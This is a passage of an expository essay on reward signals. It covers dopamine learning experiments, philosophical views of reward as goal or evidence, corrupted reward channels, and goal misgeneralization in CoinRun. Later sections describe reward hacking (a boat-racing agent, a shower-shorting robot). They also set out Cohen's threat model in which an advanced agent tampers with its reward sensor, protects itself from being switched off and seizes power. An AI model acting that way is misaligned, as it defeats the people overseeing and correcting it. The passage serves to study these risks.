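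The retrospective model predicts this. It updates the backward probability only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. Bayes' rule works only if the probability and the rates cover the same stretch of the past, so when rewards are rare, each one has to be given more weight in the backward probability.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly as those that had fifty. Extra tones during the long waits made no difference. Extra rewards of chocolate milk also made no difference, which suggests that the brain counts each kind of reward separately.

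They also fitted the competing models to the data. On a score where lower is better, the retrospective model scored 347 and a standard prediction-error model scored 446. Adding the rule about waiting times to a prediction-error model brought its score to 353, though it still learned too slowly at long waits and missed some features of the dopamine response. Since this one change closed most of the gap, the experiment seems to count more against the usual assumption that the learning rate doesn't depend on the wait than against prediction errors as such.

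### Erasing a memory

A second experiment tests the backward-looking part more directly. Animals that stop responding to a cue because the reward no longer follows usually relearn it very quickly once the rewards return, so they can't have forgotten it. Some defenders of prediction error propose that the animal infers a hidden context in which the cue means nothing, and keeps the old prediction for when the old context returns. On the retrospective account, the memory survives because the brain updates it only when a reward arrives.

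The retrospective account therefore implies that rewards without the cue erase the memory. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. They then stopped rewarding A. Mice that heard only A during this phase later relearned it within a few trials. Mice that also kept getting rewards after B relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the moment of those rewards, the mice relearned A quickly, so the erasure seems to depend on dopamine.

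One hidden-context model could explain the difference between the first two groups, since continued rewards might make the mice think the old context still applied. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the mice had five days of A without rewards, then days of B with rewards. Under this model, the mice should have stored the memory of A safely under the old context before B returned. They still relearned A slowly, as the retrospective account predicts.

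The defenders also have evidence. Qian and colleagues, whose work Jeong and colleagues discuss, found that extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more if they arrive without warning than if a second cue announces them. Simple backward counting would predict the same effect in both cases, because neither kind of reward follows the original cue. Jeong and colleagues reply that animals partly confuse cues that lead to the same reward, so a reward after the second cue also counts a little in favour of the first. They point to signs of this in both teams' data. But the confusion has to be added to the retrospective model, and they acknowledge that neither side's models naturally include it. Both 2026 experiments also come from the laboratory that developed the retrospective account, so a test by its critics would be especially informative.

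The accounts may also differ on what an animal learns from sweeteners. On the retrospective account, tasting sweetness without sugar would make sweet drinks less attractive to the animal but would not erase its memory that sugar comes with a sweet taste. To erase that memory, the animal would need to get sugar without sweetness, for example through a tube into its stomach. The experiments used tones, which have no built-in appeal, so extending their results to sweetness is only a guess.

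## Is a reward signal the goal itself, or evidence about the goal?

Suppose someone could press a button that set off their brain's reward signals directly, as often as they liked. If the signal is the goal, pressing the button is the best thing they could do, and walking away is a mistake. If the signal is only evidence that something good has happened, pressing the button produces false evidence and nothing of value, so walking away is sensible. Before inferring the reward behind someone's choices, an observer therefore has to decide whether to look for the signal itself or for what it indicates.

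In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a single number that is also its goal. De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in people obviously plays both roles, and calls this the puzzle of reward. A signal that a newborn can learn from has to be simple and built in, like the taste of fat, but an adult may ultimately want the truth or their children's happiness.

### The innate signal

Nativists identify reward with the signals that food, sex and injury trigger from birth. Anything else, such as a banknote, gets its value by predicting those signals. The strongest argument for this view is that learning has to start somewhere. In the prediction-error formula, experience changes the animal's expectations, but something that experience hasn't shaped must correct them. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, similarly calls a person's innate reward function their most fundamental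 values, because people learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends, and would have learned to value other things in other circumstances.

If the innate signals are the goal itself, then science and love are ways of getting them, and the best life is one spent pressing the button. De Font-Reaulx objects that we treat such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and can resist it on reflection. A nativist can reply that the person who stops scrolling expects to feel worse later if they continue. But that reply fails if the button always works, because the person pressing it has no reason to expect to feel worse later.

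Butlin offers a partial defence of nativism. If progress in learning is innately rewarding, as some psychologists and AI researchers have proposed, a life full of reward would include knowledge and skill as well as food and company. This makes nativism less bleak, but the button could imitate those signals too. Butlin also notes that many philosophers judge a life of simulated experience not to be good, but opinions about an imaginary machine are fairly weak evidence of what people would do with a real one.

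### Progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from the fact that nature doesn't hand out points. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, and the animal has to work out for itself how good it is. They propose that an agent has "setpoints", meaning internal states that it is trying to reach, and that reward is progress towards them. If $d_t$ is the distance from the setpoints at time $t$, the reward is

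$$R_{t+1} = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the setpoint is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} = 3.16$. A unit of water reduces that to 2.24, a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it to 3, a reward of 0.16. After two units of water, food and water are equally rewarding, at 0.41 each. Defining reward as the reduction in distance therefore explains, without a separate assumption, why a drink is worth less to an animal that has had several.

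Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire further setpoints for things like money, health and moral worth. A school student decides to become a lawyer without comparing every possible future, and then studies, or turns down a party, because it brings her closer to that goal. They also cite a finding that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful.

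In a brain-imaging study by Juechems and colleagues, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on how many they had of the scarcer animal. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how much each choice evened up the numbers, regardless of the total. This suggests that the brain can track progress towards a balance. But people earned money for balance, so the study can't show that they seek it without that incentive. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that some behaviour has nothing to do with setpoints, such as eating more dessert when full.

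The view's main difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. Setpoints for food and water may be innate, but a wish to become a lawyer isn't. The usual answer is that people choose goals for the reward they expect, which is circular if reward is progress towards a goal. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge the problem and admit they don't know the answer, but suggest that people reason from simple needs to more complex goals, or pick goals up from friends and advertising. If the reasoning starts from hunger and thirst, the career in law is a means to food and water, and the view reverts to nativism. If the goals come from friends, that still doesn't explain why people adopt some of their friends' goals and ignore others.

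There is also a catch for an observer. Give each state the score $\Phi = -d$, its distance from the setpoint with a minus sign. The reward for progress is then

$$R_{t+1} = \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] - (1-\gamma)\,d_{t+1}$$

The part in brackets is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that enjoys getting closer to its setpoint therefore behaves exactly like one that is penalised at every step by a tenth of the remaining distance. Its choices can show where the setpoint is, but not whether approaching it feels good or being away from it feels bad.

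### Evidence about value

De Font-Reaulx's own answer is that the mind learns from the reward signal but tries to obtain a hidden quantity, "basic value", for which the signal is only evidence. Similarly, the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away something is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. A sweet taste likewise raises the estimated value of a drink, but the taste is not itself that value. On this view, pressing the reward button is like setting up an optical illusion for yourself, which no longer fools you once you know how it works.

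John Wentworth and David Lorell reach much the same view in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They start from how people talk. Someone who says "I thought I wanted this, but then I tried it and it was pretty meh" is reporting a mistaken belief about their own values. They propose that reward supplies the evidence for beliefs about values.

Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time:

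1. The dish tastes good, and the person concludes that it is valuable.
2. Someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae. The person feels disgust, a negative reward signal, and lowers the estimate.
3. Someone else says that they are very healthy. The person already values health, so the estimate rises again without any reward signal.
4. On reflection, the person realises that they feel disgust at putting any insect in their mouth. The disgust would have come whether or not eating larvae conflicts with their values, so it says little about those values, and they partly undo the earlier reduction.

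Statisticians call the last step explaining away. A cough suggests a cold, but much less so in someone who has just walked through smoke. Suppose the person initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a dish conflicts with their values, and that disgust follows 90% of the time if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Feeling disgust then raises the probability of a conflict to 90%. If a reflex against insects would also produce disgust 95% of the time by itself, the same feeling raises the probability only to 51%.

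This fourth step supports the view most strongly. A nativist can explain the third step, because health predicts later rewards, but would say the disgust really makes the meal worse, whatever caused it. The person in the example treats the disgust as an error, though they may still feel some of it, just as an optical illusion still looks the same to someone who knows how it works.

The view also predicts caution. The forum user paul_dfr argues that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later learn that what it thought was valuable isn't.

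Addiction is harder to explain, because people who know how a drug produces its rush still become addicted. Knowing the cause of a signal doesn't always stop the brain from learning from it. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a *rational* agent of this kind would leave the button alone. That may well be true, but limiting the claim to rational agents makes the view partly an account of how people ought to treat their reward signals.

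### Is there anything for the evidence to be about?

One could object that reward signals aren't evidence of anything, because nobody has an instrument for measuring basic value, whereas we can check an estimate of distance with a tape measure.

De Font-Reaulx replies with the example of Kurt, who devotes his life to holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by what he takes to be holy, even if nothing in the world is holy. Basic value is likewise whatever quantity the mind represents and acts on, and it is a separate question whether anything in the world makes those representations accurate. This account explains Kurt's behaviour, but it helps less with the reward button, because we can call the button's signals misleading only if there is some standard they fail to meet.

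Wentworth and Lorell offer such a standard in a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. Their example is a video of a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict, rightly or wrongly, that it will be there later. The object is "a thing" because assuming a single object is the shortest way to describe all the images. They argue that a person's values are real in the same sense if a consistent set of values is the shortest way to describe most of that person's reward signals. A drug rush is like half the screen suddenly turning blue, which viewers attribute to a fault in the television. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people's reward signals might lack such a pattern, in which case the sceptic would be right.

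One reader of the post pointed out that some people don't regard a drug rush as a fault and say they love the drug. Whether someone treats the rush as "me" or as an intrusion may depend on which self-image feels better, and the reward system produces that feeling too. Wentworth and Lorell argue that taking the drug and being a person who takes it can have different values, each with its own evidence. But then the evidence that the rush is a fault comes from the reward system, which also produces the rush.

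Another reader imagined someone who has lost all reward signals and gets a device for programming new ones, and asked what that person could learn from signals they had written themselves. The reply compares the signals to a company's database and the person's remembered values to a backup copy. Engineers may restore the database from the backup after a crash, but they normally treat the database as the authority. This seems right about ordinary life, but the person with the device would have only their remembered values to guide what they program.

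The signals might instead be about usefulness for survival and reproduction. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue. On this view, a signal is wrong when it misrepresents adaptive value, so the pleasure of a calorie-free sweetener is probably a mistake. Wentworth and Lorell reject the idea that evolution's "intentions" determine what the signals are about. For them, a person's values are the pattern in the signals that person actually gets, whatever those signals evolved to do.

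### Habits of thought

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* approaches the question from how learning algorithms work. In REINFORCE, one of the algorithms it covers, an artificial agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, collects a total reward $G$, and then changes its network's parameters $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The formula makes the action more likely in similar situations, by an amount that depends on the reward. Nothing in it requires the network to represent reward or to want it.

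Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's computations at those moments, which are about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it also understands that if it pressed the button, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish lying around. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner thinks people avoid wireheading, which means stimulating their own reward signals, for the same reason. They have come to care about things such as dogs, and they don't want to stop caring about them.

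One objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward. If the person sometimes presses the button by mistake, a robot that pursues button presses will earn more than one that pursues a clean floor, so training should gradually favour it. Turner replies that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If every rewarded action also put rubbish in the bin, training can't favour pursuing reward over pursuing binned rubbish, just as an animal that has only tasted sugar water can't learn whether sweetness or calories matter. This reply depends on reward and the intended result always occurring together in training, and with fallible human trainers they often don't.

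The claim is also narrower than the title suggests. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to algorithms like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan ahead. Agents that learn to predict future reward and choose plans by those predictions are much more closely connected to reward, and people are probably more like these agents. Turner had also not analysed systems that start out as language models. These have already been trained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have.

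Even Turner's evidence from people is mixed. Turner concedes that some people care strongly about reward and many care weakly, and suspects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure.

### The value function that judges plans

Steven Byrnes places the gap between signal and goal inside the learning system. In the systems he describes in *Reward Function Design*, the reward function responds to what has happened, while a learned value function evaluates plans before the agent acts on them. Training moves the value function's estimates towards the reward that plans actually bring, but those estimates can be far off for plans the agent has never tried.

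His example is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the value function scores it as bad, and the person acts on the value function. Because they never take the drug, they never get the reward that would correct the value function. Some people go further and change the reward to match their judgement, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

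Suppose the drug's value is −5 in the person's value function, its immediate reward is 10, and each dose closes a fifth of the gap between the two. One dose would raise the value estimate to −2, and a second would raise it to 0.4. A third dose would then look worthwhile by the person's own value function. The person can keep their present judgement by refusing the first dose.

In an earlier post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes the whole system as maximising reward and the planning part as following desires. This distinction helps explain why Turner and his critics can both sound right. The learning process works towards reward, but the desires that guide planning may be for something else, at least until experience corrects them.

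Philosophers of desire disagree along similar lines. Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder hold that people desire what their reward system treats as a reward when they receive it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) holds that people desire what the system predicts will be rewarding. In Pober's example, Marge is sure she will hate frogs' legs, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory apparently implies that she had the desire before her first bite, whereas Pober's implies that she acquired it by eating. The difference matters for addicts, whose reward systems, as Pober interprets the neuroscience, consistently predict more reward from the drug than it brings. Their choices would therefore reveal the inflated prediction, and an observer who mistook it for the reward received would overestimate how much they enjoy the drug.

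Byrnes is wary of asking whether reward "is" the goal or evidence about it. He replied to paul_dfr that a reward function is whatever fills a certain slot in a learning algorithm, and that how the trained agent relates to it depends on the algorithm. He thinks neither description fits the human case well.

### What an observer would recover

These views disagree about which quantity lies behind a person's choices, and about how long it stays the same:

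| What the reward signal is | What choices reveal | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal itself | How much of the innate signal the person expects | The innate reward function largely is; the expectations change with learning |
| Progress towards acquired goals | The goals, and how far away the person is | Until the person adopts new goals, if the observer can also measure hunger and other internal states |
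| Evidence about value | The person's current estimate of value | The estimate isn't; the value behind it may be |
| A force that shapes habits | Whatever habits past rewards strengthened, which may not fit any single reward function | While no further learning takes place |
| A teacher of the value function | The value function's judgement of plans | Until the person tries something new |

In every row except the second, learning can change the choices while the innate reward function stays fixed. This is a problem for the methods that narrow down a reward by watching the same person in several environments, because each new environment also teaches the person something. Suppose the escamoles eater repeatedly chooses between escamoles and beans, with $\lambda = 1$. If they rate escamoles relative to beans at 0 before tasting them, 1 after tasting, −0.5 after hearing about the larvae and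 0.8 after reflection, they would choose escamoles 50%, 73%, 38% and 69% of the time. No fixed reward for escamoles fits all four percentages. An observer might conclude that the person's values keep changing, even though only their beliefs about those values have changed.

Wentworth and Lorell would distinguish a change in someone's values from a discovery about them by asking which description best fits the reward signals. If ageing or pregnancy changes a person's reward signals for years, it makes sense to say that their values have changed. If someone who thought they wanted power finds that they can't bear to step on others, and would have felt the same at any earlier time, they have learned something about values they already had. Other cases are less clear. A reader of the sequel asked about a child who grows up among hard-working peers and comes to find dutiful work rewarding, but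 might have come to love puzzles in another family. The upbringing could have revealed a value or created one. Similarly, a rat that dislikes very salty water until its body runs short of salt could have changed its values, or could have wanted a healthy salt level all along. Behaviour alone can't settle such cases, because an observer can always describe a changing reward as a fixed one that depends on another variable, such as the level of salt in the blood.

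There may also be no single reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Butlin notes that people seem to learn values through several brain systems, which might have different reward functions.

Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what people value lies in how they divide up their options, rather than in their rewards. Her example is Masha, who has left Orthodox-style religious practice and no longer believes meat and dairy must be kept apart, but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" If she had asked "spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else. An observer who lists every dish on the menu as an option will infer that she prefers the dish she chose to all the others, including ones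 she never compared it with.

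## When can a true reward be learned from a signal that is sometimes wrong?

An agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about what is valuable has to learn from that evidence, but only some of the signal's errors cancel out as the agent gains experience.

De Font-Reaulx separates them by adding a hidden parameter $\theta$ to the usual decision process. This parameter determines how good each step really is, and the agent never sees that value, $u_\theta(s,a,s')$. After each step, the agent gets an observation $o$ that depends on both what happened and $\theta$. An agent with enough computing power could keep a probability for every possible $\theta$ and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, but a much simpler method can also work. The agent computes its prediction error using the observation in place of the reward, then learns from that error as usual.

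If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and visits them all often enough, the estimates converge on the true values as long as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[o \mid s,a,s'\right] = u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s')$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. The signal can be wrong on any occasion, but for each kind of step it must be right on average.

Suppose fruit is worth 1 and gives a signal of 1 on average, while a sweetened drink is worth 0 but gives a signal of 1.5 on average. Each signal also has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 100 trials reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.1, but the drink's average signal is still close to 1.5. The table shows how likely the agent is to rank fruit above this drink, and above a drink whose signal is right on average.

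| Average signal from the drink | After one trial of each | After 100 trials of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the true value | 76% | Over 99.99% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 0.02% |

With the misleading drink, the agent gets worse as it gains experience. At first, its random errors sometimes lead it to the right answer, but this happens less often after more trials.

The condition is stricter than the agent needs to choose well. If every signal were twice the true value, all the estimates would double and the agent would still choose fruit. Errors that take the form of potential shaping would also leave the best policy unchanged. The drink's error does harm because it reverses the ranking.

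An agent that knew the drink's signal was 1.5 too high could subtract the excess. The Bayesian version can do this only if the agent correctly models how its signals arise.

### Corrupted rewards

Tom Everitt and colleagues ask how an agent could cope without that knowledge in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the signal that the agent observes:

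$$\hat R(s) = C_s\left(\dot R(s)\right)$$

The signal and the true reward may be equal in most states. In one real exception, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning boat would have, but lost every race. In a made-up example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reads the maximum reward.

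If the reward signal can be corrupted in any way, the robot cannot determine that it should leave the shower, because the signals for showering and for baking cakes could each be false. Everitt and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss in this setting is at least half the largest possible, a result that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that every signal stays the same. Suppose that over $t$ steps in the first world, the best policy earns $M$, the worst earns $m$ and the robot earns $G$. The robot gets the same signals in the mirror world, so it behaves the same way and earns $t-G$, while the best policy there earns $t-m$. The robot therefore falls short of the best policy by $M-G$ in the first world and by $G-m$ in the second. These shortfalls add up to $M-m$, so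 at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more.

An agent can do badly even if few states give false signals. Suppose the agent knows that at most two of 100 states do. It can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can still lose 0.99 per step forever, out of a maximum of 1, whether it maximises the signal or uses the signal only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects.

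More data doesn't help because the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, and every visit gives the same number. After visiting all 100 states, the agent settles in the one that seems best. But it could get exactly the same signals in another possible world, where that state is worth 0.01 and the state with the lowest signal is worth 1. Only two signals have to be false in that world, and the agent can't tell the two worlds apart by visiting the states again.

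This is a worst case. If false signals were rare and scattered at random, an agent that treated reward signals as evidence would probably do well. In the boat race and the shower, however, the false signals are exactly where an agent looking for high reward will go. An agent that treats reward as evidence, as the philosophical argument recommends, can therefore still be misled if it can't tell which evidence is false.

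### Reports from other states

The way out is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can get either

- a report from one state that it knows to be safe, or
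- reports from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that could be corrupt.

Three reports are enough if at most one state is corrupt, and five are enough if at most two are, because most of the reports must then be true. Fewer are enough if they all agree. If the reports from the kitchen and the hall both say that showering is worth 0, and only one room can be corrupt, the robot can trust that value. It needs a third report only if the first two disagree.

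In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so the condition fails whenever corruption is possible. By contrast, an agent can learn about almost any state from stories, wherever it is in almost all cases, and a supervisor can evaluate situations while the agent is safely back in the laboratory.

Watching what a person does is an intermediate case, since their actions reveal something about the states they could soon reach but little about distant ones. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two rooms. In the second room, a faulty sensor always makes the person appear to be trying to stay. The agent would observe the same thing whether the person likes the second room or prefers the first and the sensor is wrong. If the agent thinks faults are rare, it will conclude that the person likes the second room, and it will stay there forever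 even if the person prefers the first.

The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets a report, not on what the report is about. This is plausible for a broken sensor, but less so for mistaken people. If everyone believes the sweetened drink is nourishing, a hundred reports will agree and all will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that human irrationality probably needs different assumptions.

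### Choosing at random among the best-looking states

Their experiments test another remedy, for agents that can't get reports from elsewhere. A "quantilising" agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a signal above a threshold, and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. For example, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, it loses at most about 0.06 per step on average.

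The test environment was a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile gave a signal of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action, took a random action 10% of the time.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
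|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax choices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, where it observed an average reward of about 0.92 but earned almost no true reward. The quantilising agents did much better on average, though their results varied widely because a single choice determined the outcome of each run.

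All three thresholds admit only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. Choosing evenly among them would earn 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals match these figures well. With one goal, all three agents earned less than 0.45, and the one with the highest threshold did hardly better than softmax Q-learning, which choosing evenly can't explain.

### The world or the sensor

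De Font-Reaulx and Everitt both build their agents to assume that the reward signal carries information about something other than itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must infer its goal from its observations. They argue that the agent can never rule out that its goal is the reward signal itself.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and an agent receives it as a reward. The agent might believe that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all the data as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

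The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. No experiment can refute the second, because any reward the agent receives comes through the camera. An agent that then tries to maximise the number the camera records no longer has a reason to improve the world.

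The full argument has six assumptions. Cohen goes through the first five in the interview, and an article carried by Startup Daily includes the last:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the box is a far more plausible source of reward than the camera.
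4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. It has some way to gain enough power to secure the camera.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that power.

The first four imply that the agent will experiment and then pursue the number the sensor reports. The last two make this dangerous, since the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids or people.

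Cohen points out where some of the assumptions fail. A chess program would violate the third, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory that includes the Earth and the computer running the game. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

One interviewer suggested covering the number during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. But this hypothesis is more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether such measures could make it too implausible to be worth testing.

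The other interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just rewrite its own memory, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch the agent off, so even an agent whose goal was a particular number in its memory would need to protect itself first.

A more basic objection is that the agent may not want reward at all. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can have only one. An agent could correctly believe that its reward comes from the camera and still not be a reward optimizer.

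In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test hypotheses about what leads to reward, because they would otherwise fail at some tasks. The interview gives the example of an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out within the first few rounds what each game rewards.

This is a good reason to expect such agents to investigate their rewards, but it doesn't show what they will do with what they find. Someone learning a new game may study the score closely to find out how to win without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard. The argument works for agents that take their goal from whatever best predicts their reward, but it is much weaker for agents that already have a goal and use reward only to learn how to achieve it.

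Reports from other states don't solve this problem either, because they also reach the agent through its sensors. An agent that assumes the signals are about the world can use these reports to correct a false signal, but the same data also fit the hypothesis "my goal is to receive good reports". An agent that starts with the right assumption can keep it, but could not have learned it from the signals alone.

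### Whether reward teaches an agent about the world

Even an agent that wants to maximise true reward has to know the state of the world that reward depends on. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a good deal about the world if it keeps performing well when conditions change.

What it must have learned is a causal model, which describes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. Such a model predicts what happens when someone intervenes, whereas a record of what usually occurs together may not. Richens and Everitt consider changes that set a variable to a new value or shift it, and random mixtures of such changes. They prove three results, which hold for almost all the tasks they consider:

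- If an agent acts optimally under every such change, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its reward.
- If it acts almost optimally, its choices determine an approximate model. For small losses, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, and weak causal links may be missing.
- Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy after any such change, and an approximate one is enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

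The proof of the first result relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor gets a reward of 1 for treating an infected patient or leaving a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter tells the doctor that each patient in a new ward has been deliberately infected with probability $m$ and otherwise left as before. If the ordinary infection rate is $p$, the doctor should start treating everyone once $m + (1-m)p$ exceeds 0.5. A doctor who switches at $m = 0.375$ must be acting as if $p$ were 0.2. Repeating the test while changing other variables, such as exposure to the infection, shows how those variables affect one another.

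This resembles how Amin and Singh use gambles with known probabilities to measure an optimal agent's reward, except that here the experimenter knows the reward and infers the probabilities.

The theorems assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the part of the world that determines its reward. This excludes most of the decision processes discussed so far, because actions in them affect later states. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to these processes. The agent must also do well under a very wide range of changes, and an agent that copes with fewer may have learned less. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an optimal agent that optimizes only for the immediate result doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities at all.

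The theorems also don't imply that training on a simple reward signal will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data are compatible with several causal models, the agent can't learn which one is right, so it can't perform well under all the changes.

A good causal model doesn't make the agent pursue the true reward, either. An agent rewarded for the number its camera sees would need to understand the box, the camera and anything that could come between them. It would then know both how good the world is and how to get a high number without improving the world.

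*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) shows, in a single environment, how selective the learning can be. The environment is a simulated turbofan, a type of jet engine, whose true condition the researchers know. That condition consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and dust and other deposits, which hide the wear until the agent orders maintenance to clear them. The agent sees only noisy sensor readings, under several operating conditions.

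The researchers compared two ways of training an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns those readings into an internal summary. One used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, so the encoder learned whatever helped the agent earn reward. The other used JEPA, which learns from the stream of sensor readings without any reward. They then tested how well each part of the engine's true condition could be read from the summary.

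| Training | Deposits | Underlying wear |
|---|---|---|
| From reward (PPO) | Tracked | Discarded |
| From the sensor readings (JEPA) | Ignored | Recovered better than with PPO |

The agent trained on reward tracked the deposits because it had to decide when to clear them. Information about the wear underneath was much less useful to it, even though wear is part of the engine's true condition. This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt, because their agents have to perform well under a far wider range of changes.

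Training an encoder on the sensor readings, freezing it, and then training a policy on top of it with PPO worked best. The agent earned as much reward as one trained on reward from start to finish, and its encoder retained more information about wear. The researchers could also reuse the encoder for other tasks, where the reward might depend on different parts of the engine's condition.

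## Do rewards learned by AI systems respond to the right causes?

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is always correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which during training was always next to the wall at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

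During training, going right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not reinforce one goal over the other. Sweetness and calories are likewise always paired for an animal that has only ever tasted sugar water. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

The agent's score can hide this. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The first agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

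More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the top right corner.

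### Behind the patient's head

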